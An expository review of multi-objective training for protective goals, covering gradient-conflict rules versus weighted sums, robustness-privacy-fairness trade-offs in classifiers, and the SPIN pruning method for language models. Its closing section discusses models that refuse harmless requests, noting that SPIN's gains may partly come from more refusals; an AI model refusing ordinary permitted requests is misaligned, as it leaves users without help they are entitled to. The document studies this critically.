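In 2022, two research groups retested PCGrad, MGDA and similar rules against carefully trained weighted sums, and most of the rules' reported gains disappeared. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every objective the same weight and focused on preventing overfitting. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also varied the weights.

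### Equal weights with regularization

Kurin and colleagues tested MGDA, PCGrad, GradDrop and IMTL, a rule for choosing an update with the same cosine similarity to every gradient. They also tested a method that draws new random weights for the losses at every step. The tasks were reading two overlapping digits, labelling 40 attributes of faces, analysing street scenes, and performing the robot tasks in Meta-World's sets of 10 and 50.

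The baseline was the plain sum of the losses with standard regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. On the face dataset, the researchers tried three strengths of weight decay for every method and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They chose the best checkpoint on one set of images and measured its accuracy on another. Several earlier papers had reported results on the same images they used to choose the checkpoint.

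| Method, 40 face attributes | Test accuracy (95% interval, 3 runs) | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 90.90% ± 0.08 | 4.8 |
| Random weights | 90.99% ± 0.08 | 5.1 |
| GradDrop | 90.98% ± 0.03 | 5.0 |
| PCGrad | 90.93% ± 0.11 | 169 |
| MGDA | 90.22% ± 0.10 | 11.7 |

MGDA was the only method that clearly differed from the plain sum, and it did worse. On the robot tasks, where PCGrad had originally shown large gains, the plain sum did about as well once the researchers used a larger store of past experience, weight decay and better reward scaling. A run on the 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and nine days with PCGrad.

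On street scenes, the relative error in estimated depth was 47.6 ± 5.1 for the plain sum and 43.8 ± 5.2 for PCGrad. These intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, and PCGrad could still reduce the error by a useful amount.

Kurin and colleagues propose that the rules work partly as regularization. When they removed dropout and weight decay from the face experiment, the plain sum began to overfit sooner than the rules did, but its best checkpoint was about as good as theirs. They suggest two mechanisms:

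- MGDA and PCGrad can stop where the summed loss could still fall, which resembles stopping training early.
- With three or more objectives, PCGrad's random order of corrections amounts to multiplying each gradient by a partly random factor. Noise of this kind can steer training towards flatter regions of the loss surface, which may reduce overfitting.

In one test, a version of GradDrop that dropped gradient entries at random, whether or not they conflicted, did about as well as the original.

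### Varying the weights

Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into French and one of Chinese, German or Romanian. They used small models, with 120 million parameters, so that the languages would interfere more. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average has the same effect as weighting the losses. Nine shares and six learning rates gave 54 models for each trade-off curve. The rules used the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps. They trained 589 translation models in total, each for 12 to 28 hours.

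With Chinese or German as the second language, every rule landed on the curve that the weighted sums had already traced. In most runs the weights that the rules assigned barely moved during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. (The weighted sum did get nine times as many runs as PCGrad, but it needed them to trace a whole curve.)

Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once, while the rules stayed close to equal weights and did noticeably worse. This is some evidence against the regularization proposal, since regularization should matter most when a dataset is small.

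The researchers also trained 3,688 image models. On street scenes, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth, and most of the best trade-offs gave labelling less than a fifth of the weight. Equal weights were therefore a poor choice, contrary to what Kurin and colleagues had found on the same dataset.

Computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved results in both French and Chinese. For these models, adding layers was a better use of computing time than correcting gradients.

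### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Any exact minimum of a positively weighted sum is Pareto optimal. If every loss is convex, each Pareto optimal point also minimizes the sum for some choice of non-negative weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so some good trade-offs may not minimize the sum for any choice of weights.

Suppose a developer can obtain only three models:

| Model | Dishonest answers | Harmful requests answered | Average |
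|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 35% | 35% | 35% |

All three are Pareto optimal, because none is at least as good as another on both measures. If *w* is the weight on honesty and 1 − *w* the weight on refusal, the weighted scores (lower is better) are 50 − 40*w* for A, 10 + 40*w* for B and 35 for C. A beats C whenever *w* is above 0.375, and B beats C whenever *w* is below 0.625, so no weighting selects C, even though a developer might well prefer it. If C scored 25% on both measures, any *w* between 0.375 and 0.625 would select it.

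The difficulty is that the attainable set isn't convex. The midpoint between A and B is 30% on both measures, and no single model does that well. Minimizing the larger of the two scores would select C. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) develops a smooth version of this approach that takes about as much computation as a weighted sum. With equal, untuned weights, it matched most other methods on the face dataset.

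Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when such gaps occur in a simple case, a linear network with one shared layer and a separate output for each of *k* tasks. If the shared layer has at least *k* units, every task can reach its own best loss and there is no trade-off. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity. The researchers analysed networks with one unit and with *k* − 1 units. In both cases, the attainable set consists of 2^(*k*−1) curved surfaces, and a balanced Pareto optimal point can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, where weighted sums can't reach it.

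In a single-unit model, weighted sums reach every Pareto optimal point if we can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. With two tasks, one flip is always enough, so weighted sums can miss points in this model only when there are three or more tasks. If the predictions are drawn at random, the chance that such a set of flips exists shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

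Hu and colleagues then trained one-unit models to predict three of the forces in a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered around solutions that did well on one or two tasks and worse on the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached.

This proves that weighted sums can miss good trade-offs, but only for linear models whose tasks share the same inputs. The researchers don't dispute the translation results, but they argue that the convex theory cannot explain why weighted sums do so well on neural networks. They propose choosing at random between two trained models for each input, which in the example would average 30% on both measures. This would work poorly for refusal, because an attacker could resend a request until model A answered it.

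Trade-offs can come from conflicting labels as well as from lack of capacity. When two objectives label the same pair of answers in opposite ways, no model of any size can satisfy both, although a weighted sum of their DPO losses can reach every compromise on that pair.

### The cost of finding the weights

The more practical defence of the rules is that a weighted sum's weights have to be tuned. Testing nine weightings at six learning rates took 54 runs for two objectives. Trying nine values for each additional weight would take 486 runs for three objectives and 39,366 for five.

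Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, reduced the computation needed to tune the weights by using population-based training. They trained 12 networks in parallel with different loss weights. Every five passes through the data, they replaced the worst quarter of the networks with copies of the best quarter and changed the copies' loss weights slightly. On images in six styles, such as photographs and sketches, a small network trained with the resulting weights reached 48.0% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for both PCGrad and CAGrad. PCGrad and CAGrad weren't designed for one task in several styles, so this comparison favors the weighted sum. On the face dataset, with a six-layer network, all methods were within about 0.1 points of each other. Royer and colleagues also found that the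 ranking of different weightings changed little with model size, so a developer could search on a small model first.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, defended the rules on harder problems, but also tested a way to replace them that takes little compute. They averaged the weights a rule assigned during a training run, emphasizing the later stages, and trained a new model with those averages as fixed weights. The figures below are average percentage changes relative to separately trained models.

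| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a rule's run | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one digit and redrawing another | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Properties of molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Equal weights were not enough here, but fixed weights recovered most of the rules' advantage, and nearly all of it on the molecules. However, fixed weights could be unstable. On the molecules, weights taken from the rule's best run gave results from about −50% to −95%, so the researchers used weights from a run with a lower learning rate. Getting weights this way also requires running the rule first. *AutoScale* (2025) instead tries to find good weights within a single training run.

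Limited capacity explains less of the rules' advantage than the linear theory might suggest. Gama and Grassi started with two street-scene tasks and made the problem harder in stages. Equal weights matched IMTL on the original two tasks, and shrinking the network made little difference. A gap between the two methods appeared when they added a third task, and it grew when they increased the number of object types from 7 to 19.

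### Whether conflict predicts the outcome

If gradient conflict caused the performance losses that the rules are meant to prevent, measuring it should help predict which models perform badly. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews tested this in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* by training three image-classification tasks alongside different sets of other tasks. The cosine between a task's gradient and the joint gradient correlated very little with the task's test accuracy. For recognizing fish, the set with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy. They also found that the rules stopped some tasks early, as the regularization proposal predicts, but this had little connection with which tasks improved.

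Royer and colleagues found that models with very frequent gradient conflict usually performed poorly, but at lower levels of conflict, its frequency was a weak predictor of performance. Conflicts often became more common late in training while the loss kept falling. Learning rate affected their frequency far more than model size did.

Gama and Grassi report a more successful predictor, the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on problems where equal weights matched the rules, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. But this measure falls as tasks are added, even without conflict. For *k* gradients of equal length at right angles, it is 1/√*k*, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven. The measure may therefore mostly reflect the number of tasks and differences in gradient length. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task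 Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) likewise identify differences in length as the main feature that distinguishes multi-task training, and find no evidence that opposing directions are specific to it.

Conflict may also be less common in large language models. *PiKE* (2025) reports that task gradients in large-scale language-model training are mostly aligned or close to orthogonal. However, it studies mixing training data from many sources, and safety objectives could behave differently.

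*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between gradient cosines and measured task relationships on a dataset in which every molecule has a label for every task. The correlation was weaker when the gradients came from sets of molecules with less overlap. Honesty and refusal datasets often share hardly any prompts, so the cosine between their gradients may reflect the difference in prompts more than any incompatibility between the goals.

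### A fair test on safety objectives

None of these comparisons trained a model for honesty, refusal or privacy. One that did would need to give every method the same total computing budget, which would include PCGrad's slower steps and every run used to search for the weighted sum's weights. It would also need to tune the learning rate and regularization separately for each method, and should vary the priority weights for rules that accept them.

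Running several random seeds is necessary but not sufficient. When Xin and colleagues simulated tuning the learning rate with only three values, as many papers do, the best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those values as between seeds. Poor tuning may also explain why published error rates for the plain sum on the face dataset range from 8.7% to 10.0%. Choosing settings and testing them on the same data adds another bias. In Xin and colleagues' own runs, the plain sum's error was 8.73% on the images used to choose settings and 9.23% on new ones. For refusal, the jailbreaks used to choose settings should therefore differ from those in the final test.

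Changing how a single score weights the objectives can also reverse a ranking. When French counted for 90% of the score and Chinese for 10%, MGDA beat PCGrad, but with equal weights PCGrad beat MGDA. A well-chosen weighted sum beat both in each case. A safety comparison should therefore plot whole trade-off curves, such as honesty against attack success rate. It should also plot how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A rule is worth using if it reaches points beyond the weighted sum's curve, or if it reliably finds a good point on that curve with less tuning.

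## Robustness, privacy and fairness in classifiers

The earliest well-studied conflicts between protective goals are in classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers can define robustness, privacy and fairness precisely for these models and test all three with little compute.

### Clean and adversarial losses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a photograph, the attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training defends against this by training on altered inputs. For each image, the training program looks for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, usually by taking several gradient steps on the pixels, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Many versions minimize a weighted sum of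 this adversarial loss and the loss on the original image, called the clean loss.

Making a classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that adversarial training on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raised accuracy on attacked test images from 0% to 46.61% but lowered it on clean ones from 95.01% to 87.25%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes this trade-off as hard to handle. It cites two explanations that place the cause in the data. One is that accuracy and robustness are inherently at odds for some data distributions. The other is that classifiers rely on features that predict the class well but that a small alteration can destroy. Additional unlabelled images have eased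 the trade-off, so some of it probably comes from having too little data.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures the conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients as the product of their lengths multiplied by one minus their cosine similarity. Unlike the usual test for gradient conflict, this score is positive whenever the two gradients are not perfectly aligned, even if they are at right angles.

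Xue and colleagues proved an upper bound on this score that grows with the square of the attack budget, which is how far the attacker may alter the input. They then trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos, a task for which they could calculate the worst attack exactly. As the budget grew, the score rose almost quadratically, and accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images. They concluded that the conflict harms accuracy. But a larger budget also makes the task harder, so the score and the errors could rise together without one causing the other.

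Xue and colleagues set a target cosine, such as 0.8. If the clean and adversarial gradients are more closely aligned than that, the update uses only the clean gradient. Otherwise, the rule takes the part of the adversarial gradient perpendicular to the clean gradient and adds enough of the clean gradient to bring the update's cosine with the clean gradient to the target. They report better accuracy on both clean and attacked images than with a weighted sum. However, the rule prioritizes the clean loss. With a target of 0.8, the update still raises the adversarial loss if the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.6. The researchers also say the rule avoids getting stuck when the gradients are exactly opposed, but their formula gives an update of zero in that case, as PCGrad does.

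*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) traces a conflict to the part of the loss that some methods use to train a model to represent an image and its altered copy in the same way. Half of this term moves the altered copy's representation towards the clean one, which removes the effect of the alteration. The other half moves the clean representation towards the altered one, which corrupts it. In the paper's one-layer illustration, with squared distance and a small alteration, the gradients of the two halves are almost exactly opposed, although a small step on both still brings the representations closer together.

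The clean loss can also help adversarial training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports an experiment with random labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. A standard form of adversarial training failed to converge because its gradients changed abruptly as the weights moved. Adding the clean loss made the gradients more stable early in training, and it converged.

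### Robust models and membership inference

Memorization matters for privacy because of membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a successful attack reveals that someone was a patient there. The attack often works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

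Song, Shokri and Mittal tested whether defenses against adversarial examples make it easier for an attacker to tell which records a model was trained on. They gave the attacker records that were equally likely to come from the training set or the test set, so random guessing would be right half the time. One attack guesses that a record is from the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Another first alters the record adversarially, then applies the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best, so the results show the worst case for privacy under each attack.

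They tested six defenses. Three train on adversarial examples found by a search, and three train on a calculated upper bound on the loss from any permitted alteration. The table compares ordinary training with a standard method that searches for adversarial examples. The last two columns apply to the robust models.

| Dataset | Membership accuracy, ordinary model | Membership accuracy, robust model | Accuracy on attacked training data | Accuracy on attacked test data |
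|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | 96.08% | 46.61% |
| Yale Face (38 people) | 55.85% | 68.83% | 99.00% | 77.63% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.12% | 64.49% | 96.91% | 68.06% |
| Phone motion sensors | 55.36% | 60.13% | 92.51% | 73.84% |

On CIFAR10, the attacker's margin over random guessing grew from about 7 to 26 percentage points. The largest relative increase was on Yale Face, where a defense based on upper bounds raised membership inference accuracy to 76.05%, a margin about 4.5 times the ordinary model's.

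Song and colleagues propose that adversarial training leaks more information about the training data because it makes the model's predictions stable around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the model. The predictions are less stable around new images, as the last two columns show, and this gives an attacker another way to tell training images from new ones.

Several experiments support this explanation:

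- The researchers retrained the CIFAR10 models without selected training images, 60 in all. The robust model's confidence in the missing images changed more than the ordinary model's did.
- When they used adversarial versions of half, three quarters or all of the training images, membership accuracy was 67.20%, 72.22% and 75.67%.
- When they raised the attack budget used in training from 2 to 8 on the pixel scale, membership accuracy rose from 66.54% to 75.67%.

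On Fashion-MNIST, the effect did not appear for the three defenses based on upper bounds. Membership inference attacks on these models were only 51% to 53% accurate, compared with 57.12% for the ordinary model. The defended models fitted even their training data poorly, so they had memorized little that an attacker could use.

Better generalization can also reduce the leak. Song and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. On Yale Face, accuracy on attacked test images rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, while membership inference accuracy fell from 68.83% to 63.14%. Robustness and privacy both improved, so at least part of the conflict was avoidable. But clean accuracy fell by about two points, and the model still leaked more than the ordinary one. They leave open whether robustness must always reduce privacy to some degree.

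All of this evidence concerns outcomes. The researchers didn't train the models on a privacy objective, so there was no privacy gradient to compare with the robustness gradient. In the terms used for language models, this is interference, probably caused by overfitting.

In a follow-up, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) argue that earlier tests may severely underestimate privacy risk, partly because they report only average accuracy. They propose a risk score for each record. Accuracy already varied widely by class in the 2019 results, where the strongest attack against the robust CIFAR10 model was right 69% of the time for one class and 91% for another.

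### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. For training, it requires that adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any set of possible models by no more than e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step works as follows:

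1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to length *C* without changing its direction.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise in proportion to *C*.
5. Step against the result, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what influence remains. Clipping can also change the direction of the average gradient. Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (5, 0.5). After clipping to length 1, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5), a turn of about 39 degrees. To first order, a step of learning rate η lowers the first example's loss by 50η without clipping but only 5η with it. The second example's loss falls by 0.5η either way.

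The original gradients are at right angles, so this happens without any conflict between the examples. If the gradients do conflict, clipping can make a step raise a group's loss instead of just lowering it more slowly. Suppose a batch has one example from a rare group, with gradient (10, 0), and four from a common group, each with gradient (−1, 1). The unclipped average is (1.2, 0.8), and a step against it lowers the rare example's loss by 12η. Clipping each gradient to length 1 first changes the average to about (−0.37, 0.57), and the step then raises the rare example's loss by 3.7η. Clipping has in effect reduced the rare example's weight, relative to the others, to a seventh of what it was.

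### Unequal losses of accuracy

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that differentially private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on about 6,000 examples of each handwritten digit except "8", for which they kept only 500 of the 5,851 examples. Without differential privacy, the model correctly classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it correctly classified 77% of eights and 98% of twos.

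Clipping or noise alone did much less damage, leaving accuracy on eights at 93%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that a rare class tends to have larger gradients because the model has learned it less well. Clipping shrinks these gradients, and the noise can then drown them out. With both in use, the model was still far from having learned the rare eights after 60 passes through the data. Their average gradient before clipping was about 110 in length, compared with about 11 for the common digits.

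They found similar effects in more realistic tasks:

- **Faces:** With 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces in the training set, private training reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for darker-skinned people.
- **Tweets:** In a model trained to recognize positive and negative tweets, accuracy fell more for African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 examples.
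- **Next-word prediction:** A private model did worse than an ordinary one for Reddit users with moderately sized vocabularies, but better for those with very small ones, because it favoured extremely common words.

Larger batches narrowed the gap between digits but weakened the privacy guarantee, and longer training didn't close the gap. Common remedies, such as showing the model rare examples more often, can't simply be added to DP-SGD because its privacy calculation depends on a limit on each example's influence.

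Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, attribute the gap mainly to the way clipping changes the gradient's direction, and cite counterexamples to the idea that unbalanced data cause it. To test this, they trained digit classifiers without noise. Accuracy on the rare eights was 93.5% when clipping changed only the length of each batch's gradient, and 84.1% when it changed only the direction. The difference was smaller for twos, at 99.0% and 96.8%.

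Their remedy multiplies every gradient in the batch by the same factor. In the two-example batch, multiplying by one tenth gives (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Their average is (0.5, 0.05), which points the same way as the original average. The method still clips any gradient that exceeds an upper limit, which it adjusts during training. They compared it with DP-SGD and with DPSGD-F, an earlier method that needs to know each training example's group. The table gives accuracy on digits and on labelling celebrity photographs by gender.

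| Training | Digit "2" | Digit "8" | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DPSGD-F | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| Shared scaling | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Shared scaling helped every group in the table without needing group labels, at essentially the same ε as DP-SGD. Accuracy on eights was still almost 19 points lower than in the non-private model. Esipova and colleagues also caution that the method addresses only the unfairness that privacy adds, not bias the model would have had anyway.

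This is better evidence about gradients than the robustness experiments provide, because the researchers changed the gradients' direction and measured the result. But the misalignment is between a single loss's gradient before and after clipping, not between a privacy gradient and a fairness gradient. Their test without noise also doesn't measure how much noise contributes. They argue that noise tends to cancel out over many steps, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that most of the damage appeared only when they combined noise with clipping.

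### Which defenses work together

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how a defense against one risk affects others. Adversarial training makes membership inference easier and widens differences in accuracy between classes. Differential privacy reduces the risk of membership inference, but it also widens accuracy gaps and can make adversarial examples easier to find. The evidence on adversarial examples is mixed, since some training settings seem to give both privacy and robustness.

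Fairness training can also make adversarial attacks and membership inference easier, partly because it moves the boundary between classes closer to some training records. Adversarial training moves the boundary further away, so the two conflict over where it should lie, although the survey doesn't compare their gradients.

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie most such side effects. They list factors that connect defenses with risks, such as the model's size and how differently it treats training records and new ones. They predict that a defense will increase a risk if it increases a factor that also increases that risk. They report that experiments supported two new predictions, one of which was that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's outputs.

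*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes Def\Con, a rule that needs no model training to predict whether two defenses will conflict when combined. If two defenses act at different stages (before, during or after training), the rule predicts a conflict only if the earlier defense relies on a weakness that the later one removes. If they act at the same stage, it predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset.

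Watermarking, for example, can conflict with backdoor removal. An owner can train a model to give a chosen answer whenever a small white patch appears in an image, then use it to prove ownership. Attackers plant hidden triggers, called backdoors, in the same way. In one experiment, fine-tuning a watermarked clothing classifier on clean data to remove backdoors reduced the watermark's success rate from 99.91% to 10.18%. None of the settings tested prevented this.

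The researchers tested 30 new pairs of defenses on clothing images and faces. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defense became less effective on either dataset. Def\Con predicted 27 of the 30 results correctly, while a simpler rule that allows combining any two defenses at different stages got 18 right. Better settings later removed one of Def\Con's three errors.

Another error involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to disable backdoors. Accuracy on attacked clothing images fell from 76.59% with adversarial training alone to 46.00% with both defenses, and on attacked faces from 37.38% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same weights store both backdoors and robustness, but they didn't test this. They judged every pair of defenses by its results, so a conflict in their study may not involve opposing gradients.

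Def\Con also predicts that any two of the five in-training defenses it covers will conflict, because the second would override the first. The five include adversarial training, differential privacy and fairness training. The researchers did not test any of these ten pairs, because combining two in-training defenses would require changing the loss, alternating between the defenses or training with one after the other. Gradient conflict is most relevant to these pairs. Earlier studies have combined some of them by changing the loss, for example by giving more weight to minority groups during adversarial training, but the survey of that work found none that combined more than two defenses.

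## Privacy and fairness in language models

Privacy and fairness mean something different in a chatbot than in a classifier. Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect a model, but a chatbot with that protection might still help a stalker look for someone's address. Researchers therefore also test how language models answer requests that involve personal information or prejudice. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models to handle privacy requests better made them handle fairness requests worse. They attributed this to weights that matter to both goals, and proposed a method, SPIN, that sets some of those weights to zero.

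### Gaining privacy and losing fairness

Qian and colleagues measure a model's "awareness" of an issue as the share of relevant requests that it handles appropriately. Privacy requests include asking for an actor's home address, and an appropriate answer doesn't reveal personal information. Fairness requests include asking whether women are less intelligent than men, and an appropriate answer avoids bias. The requests come from the safety benchmark Salad-bench, and a separate language model, MD-Judge, classifies each answer as acceptable or not.

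The training data had 1,000 questions with safe answers for each goal. The researchers searched the BeaverTails dataset for keywords such as "stereotype" and "personal information", and three people checked the results. They first fine-tuned three models on the privacy examples alone. When fairness fell, they added an equal number of fairness examples to try to restore it, and tested this on four models. The table shows results for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and for SPIN.

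| Model | Measure | Original | Privacy examples only | Privacy and fairness examples | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Privacy | 74.1% | 82.7% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| | Fairness | 66.8% | 36.5% | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Privacy | 66.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% | 71.5% |
| | Fairness | 62.3% | 52.9% | 55.7% | 63.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Privacy | 37.6% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
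| | Fairness | 55.0% | 45.1% | 40.5% | 57.8% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Privacy | 75.0% | not reported | 67.6% | 84.3% |
| | Fairness | 73.9% | not reported | 54.8% | 77.5% |

In the fifth column, fairness awareness fell on all four models even though half of the examples now showed the model how to answer fairness questions. It also fell on all four with LoRA and two other lightweight fine-tuning methods. Privacy awareness rose in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and method. On Llama2, both measures fell under every method.

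A trade-off between privacy and fairness can't explain what happened to Llama2, because neither improved. Qian and colleagues suggest that conflicts in the model's internal optimization may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning on any small dataset undoes some of the model's earlier safety training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. The training answers may also have been less careful than those Llama2 already gave.

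A second experiment fits this explanation fairly well. Qian and colleagues replaced fairness with safe handling of toxic requests. Training on privacy examples alone lowered Qwen2's safety score from 67.2% to 45.0%. Adding safety examples, which should have helped, lowered it further to 41.4%. Vicuna's score likewise fell from 39.8% to 36.7% with privacy examples alone and to 30.1% with both kinds. Mistral's score improved when safety examples were added, but it stayed below the original.

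Two experiments that the study doesn't report would help separate these explanations. The first is fine-tuning a model on the fairness examples alone. If fairness awareness still fell, the privacy objective couldn't be the cause. The second is fine-tuning on the same number of harmless, unrelated examples, which would show how much damage fine-tuning does by itself.

### How SPIN chooses weights

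SPIN changes a finished model without training it. The paper speaks of suppressing "neurons", but what it removes are individual entries in the model's weight matrices. For each matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the fairness examples. For each weight, multiply its value by the slope of the loss with respect to it, ignore the sign, and average over the examples. This importance score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
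2. Do the same with the privacy examples, and with 128 ordinary instructions that represent general ability.
3. Take the highest-scoring fraction of weights for each of the three.
4. Find the weights that are in both the fairness set and the privacy set.
5. Spare any that are also in the general-ability set, and set the rest to zero.

In three of the models, SPIN can remove at most 5 in 10 million of the weights in each matrix it edits, and in Llama2 it can remove up to twice that fraction. Each of these matrices in Mistral has about 58.7 million weights, so SPIN can remove at most about 29 of them.

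SPIN improved both measures on all four models. On Qwen2, fairness rose by 8.1 percentage points and privacy by 10.4, but on Mistral fairness rose by only 1.1 points. Full fine-tuning improved privacy more than SPIN did on both Mistral and Vicuna. SPIN also improved both measures on smaller Qwen2 models and a 13-billion-parameter Llama2. It took 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 41 for full fine-tuning and 20 for LoRA.

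Qian and colleagues varied several parts of the method on Qwen2 and other models:

- **Number of weights:** Results improved slightly as the fraction rose from 1 to 10 in 10 million. Beyond that, fairness, privacy and general ability all tended to decline.
- **Location:** Removing weights only from the attention layers, which move information between words, had almost no effect. The useful weights were in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.
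- **Scoring method:** Removing random weights didn't reliably help. Two established pruning scores, Wanda and SparseGPT, improved both measures, though less than the importance score did.
- **Data:** The gains held up with only 100 examples. They also appeared on three models when the examples contained unfair or privacy-violating answers instead of good ones.

General ability barely changed. Qwen2's average on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks rose from 53.9% to 54.5%, and the other models' averages moved by less than half a point. Some scores fell slightly. For example, Qwen2 fell from 50.7% to 48.2% on a test of recognizing that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question.

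### Important weights and opposing gradients

None of this shows that the privacy and fairness gradients conflict. Qian and colleagues compute gradients, but the importance score discards their signs, and they never report a dot product or cosine similarity between the gradients for the two goals.

Suppose a weight is 2 and the slope of the fairness loss there is 0.5, so its fairness score is 1. Its privacy score is also 1 whether the slope of the privacy loss is 0.5, which pushes the weight the same way as the fairness loss, or −0.5, which pushes it the opposite way. SPIN would select the weight in both cases. The score can also be high when a single goal has no consistent direction, because slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 on different examples cancel in the gradient but not in the score.

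SPIN's gains are hard to read as the result of removing conflict. Setting a weight to zero changes a loss by roughly minus the weight times the slope. In the example with opposing slopes, this lowers the fairness loss by 1 and raises the privacy loss by 1. To first order, removing a weight can help both goals only when the slopes have the same sign. The gains aren't strong evidence of agreement either, because removing a weight may be too large a change for the approximation, and a lower loss on the training examples isn't the same as a better awareness score. Wanda and SparseGPT also helped, and they don't use the gradient of the loss at all.

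The paper's theory is about information rather than gradients. It proves that removing components shared by two variables reduces their mutual information, which is how much one reveals about the other. To test this, the researchers used a standard measure of statistical dependence to compare each model's internal representations of fairness and privacy questions, and found less dependence after SPIN on all four models. However, the measure requires paired items, and a fairness question has no natural partner among the privacy questions, so it's unclear what the drop means.

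A more useful control would remove the same number of weights that matter to fairness or privacy but not both. If that worked equally well, the overlap would not matter. Qian and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Better answers or more refusals

SPIN may simply make models refuse more often. Refusing is usually acceptable for both kinds of request, so a model that refused everything would score high on both. After SPIN, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often in both tests. It also used phrases such as "is a stereotype" more often, so the change wasn't only in refusals.

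The paper prints 11 sample answers from the modified model, and 8 of them contain "I'm sorry". When asked which ethnic group is "backward", the model declined to discuss politics. That answer doesn't show much understanding of the problem, though MD-Judge would presumably accept it. Other answers are better, such as one that directly explains that women are not less intelligent than men.

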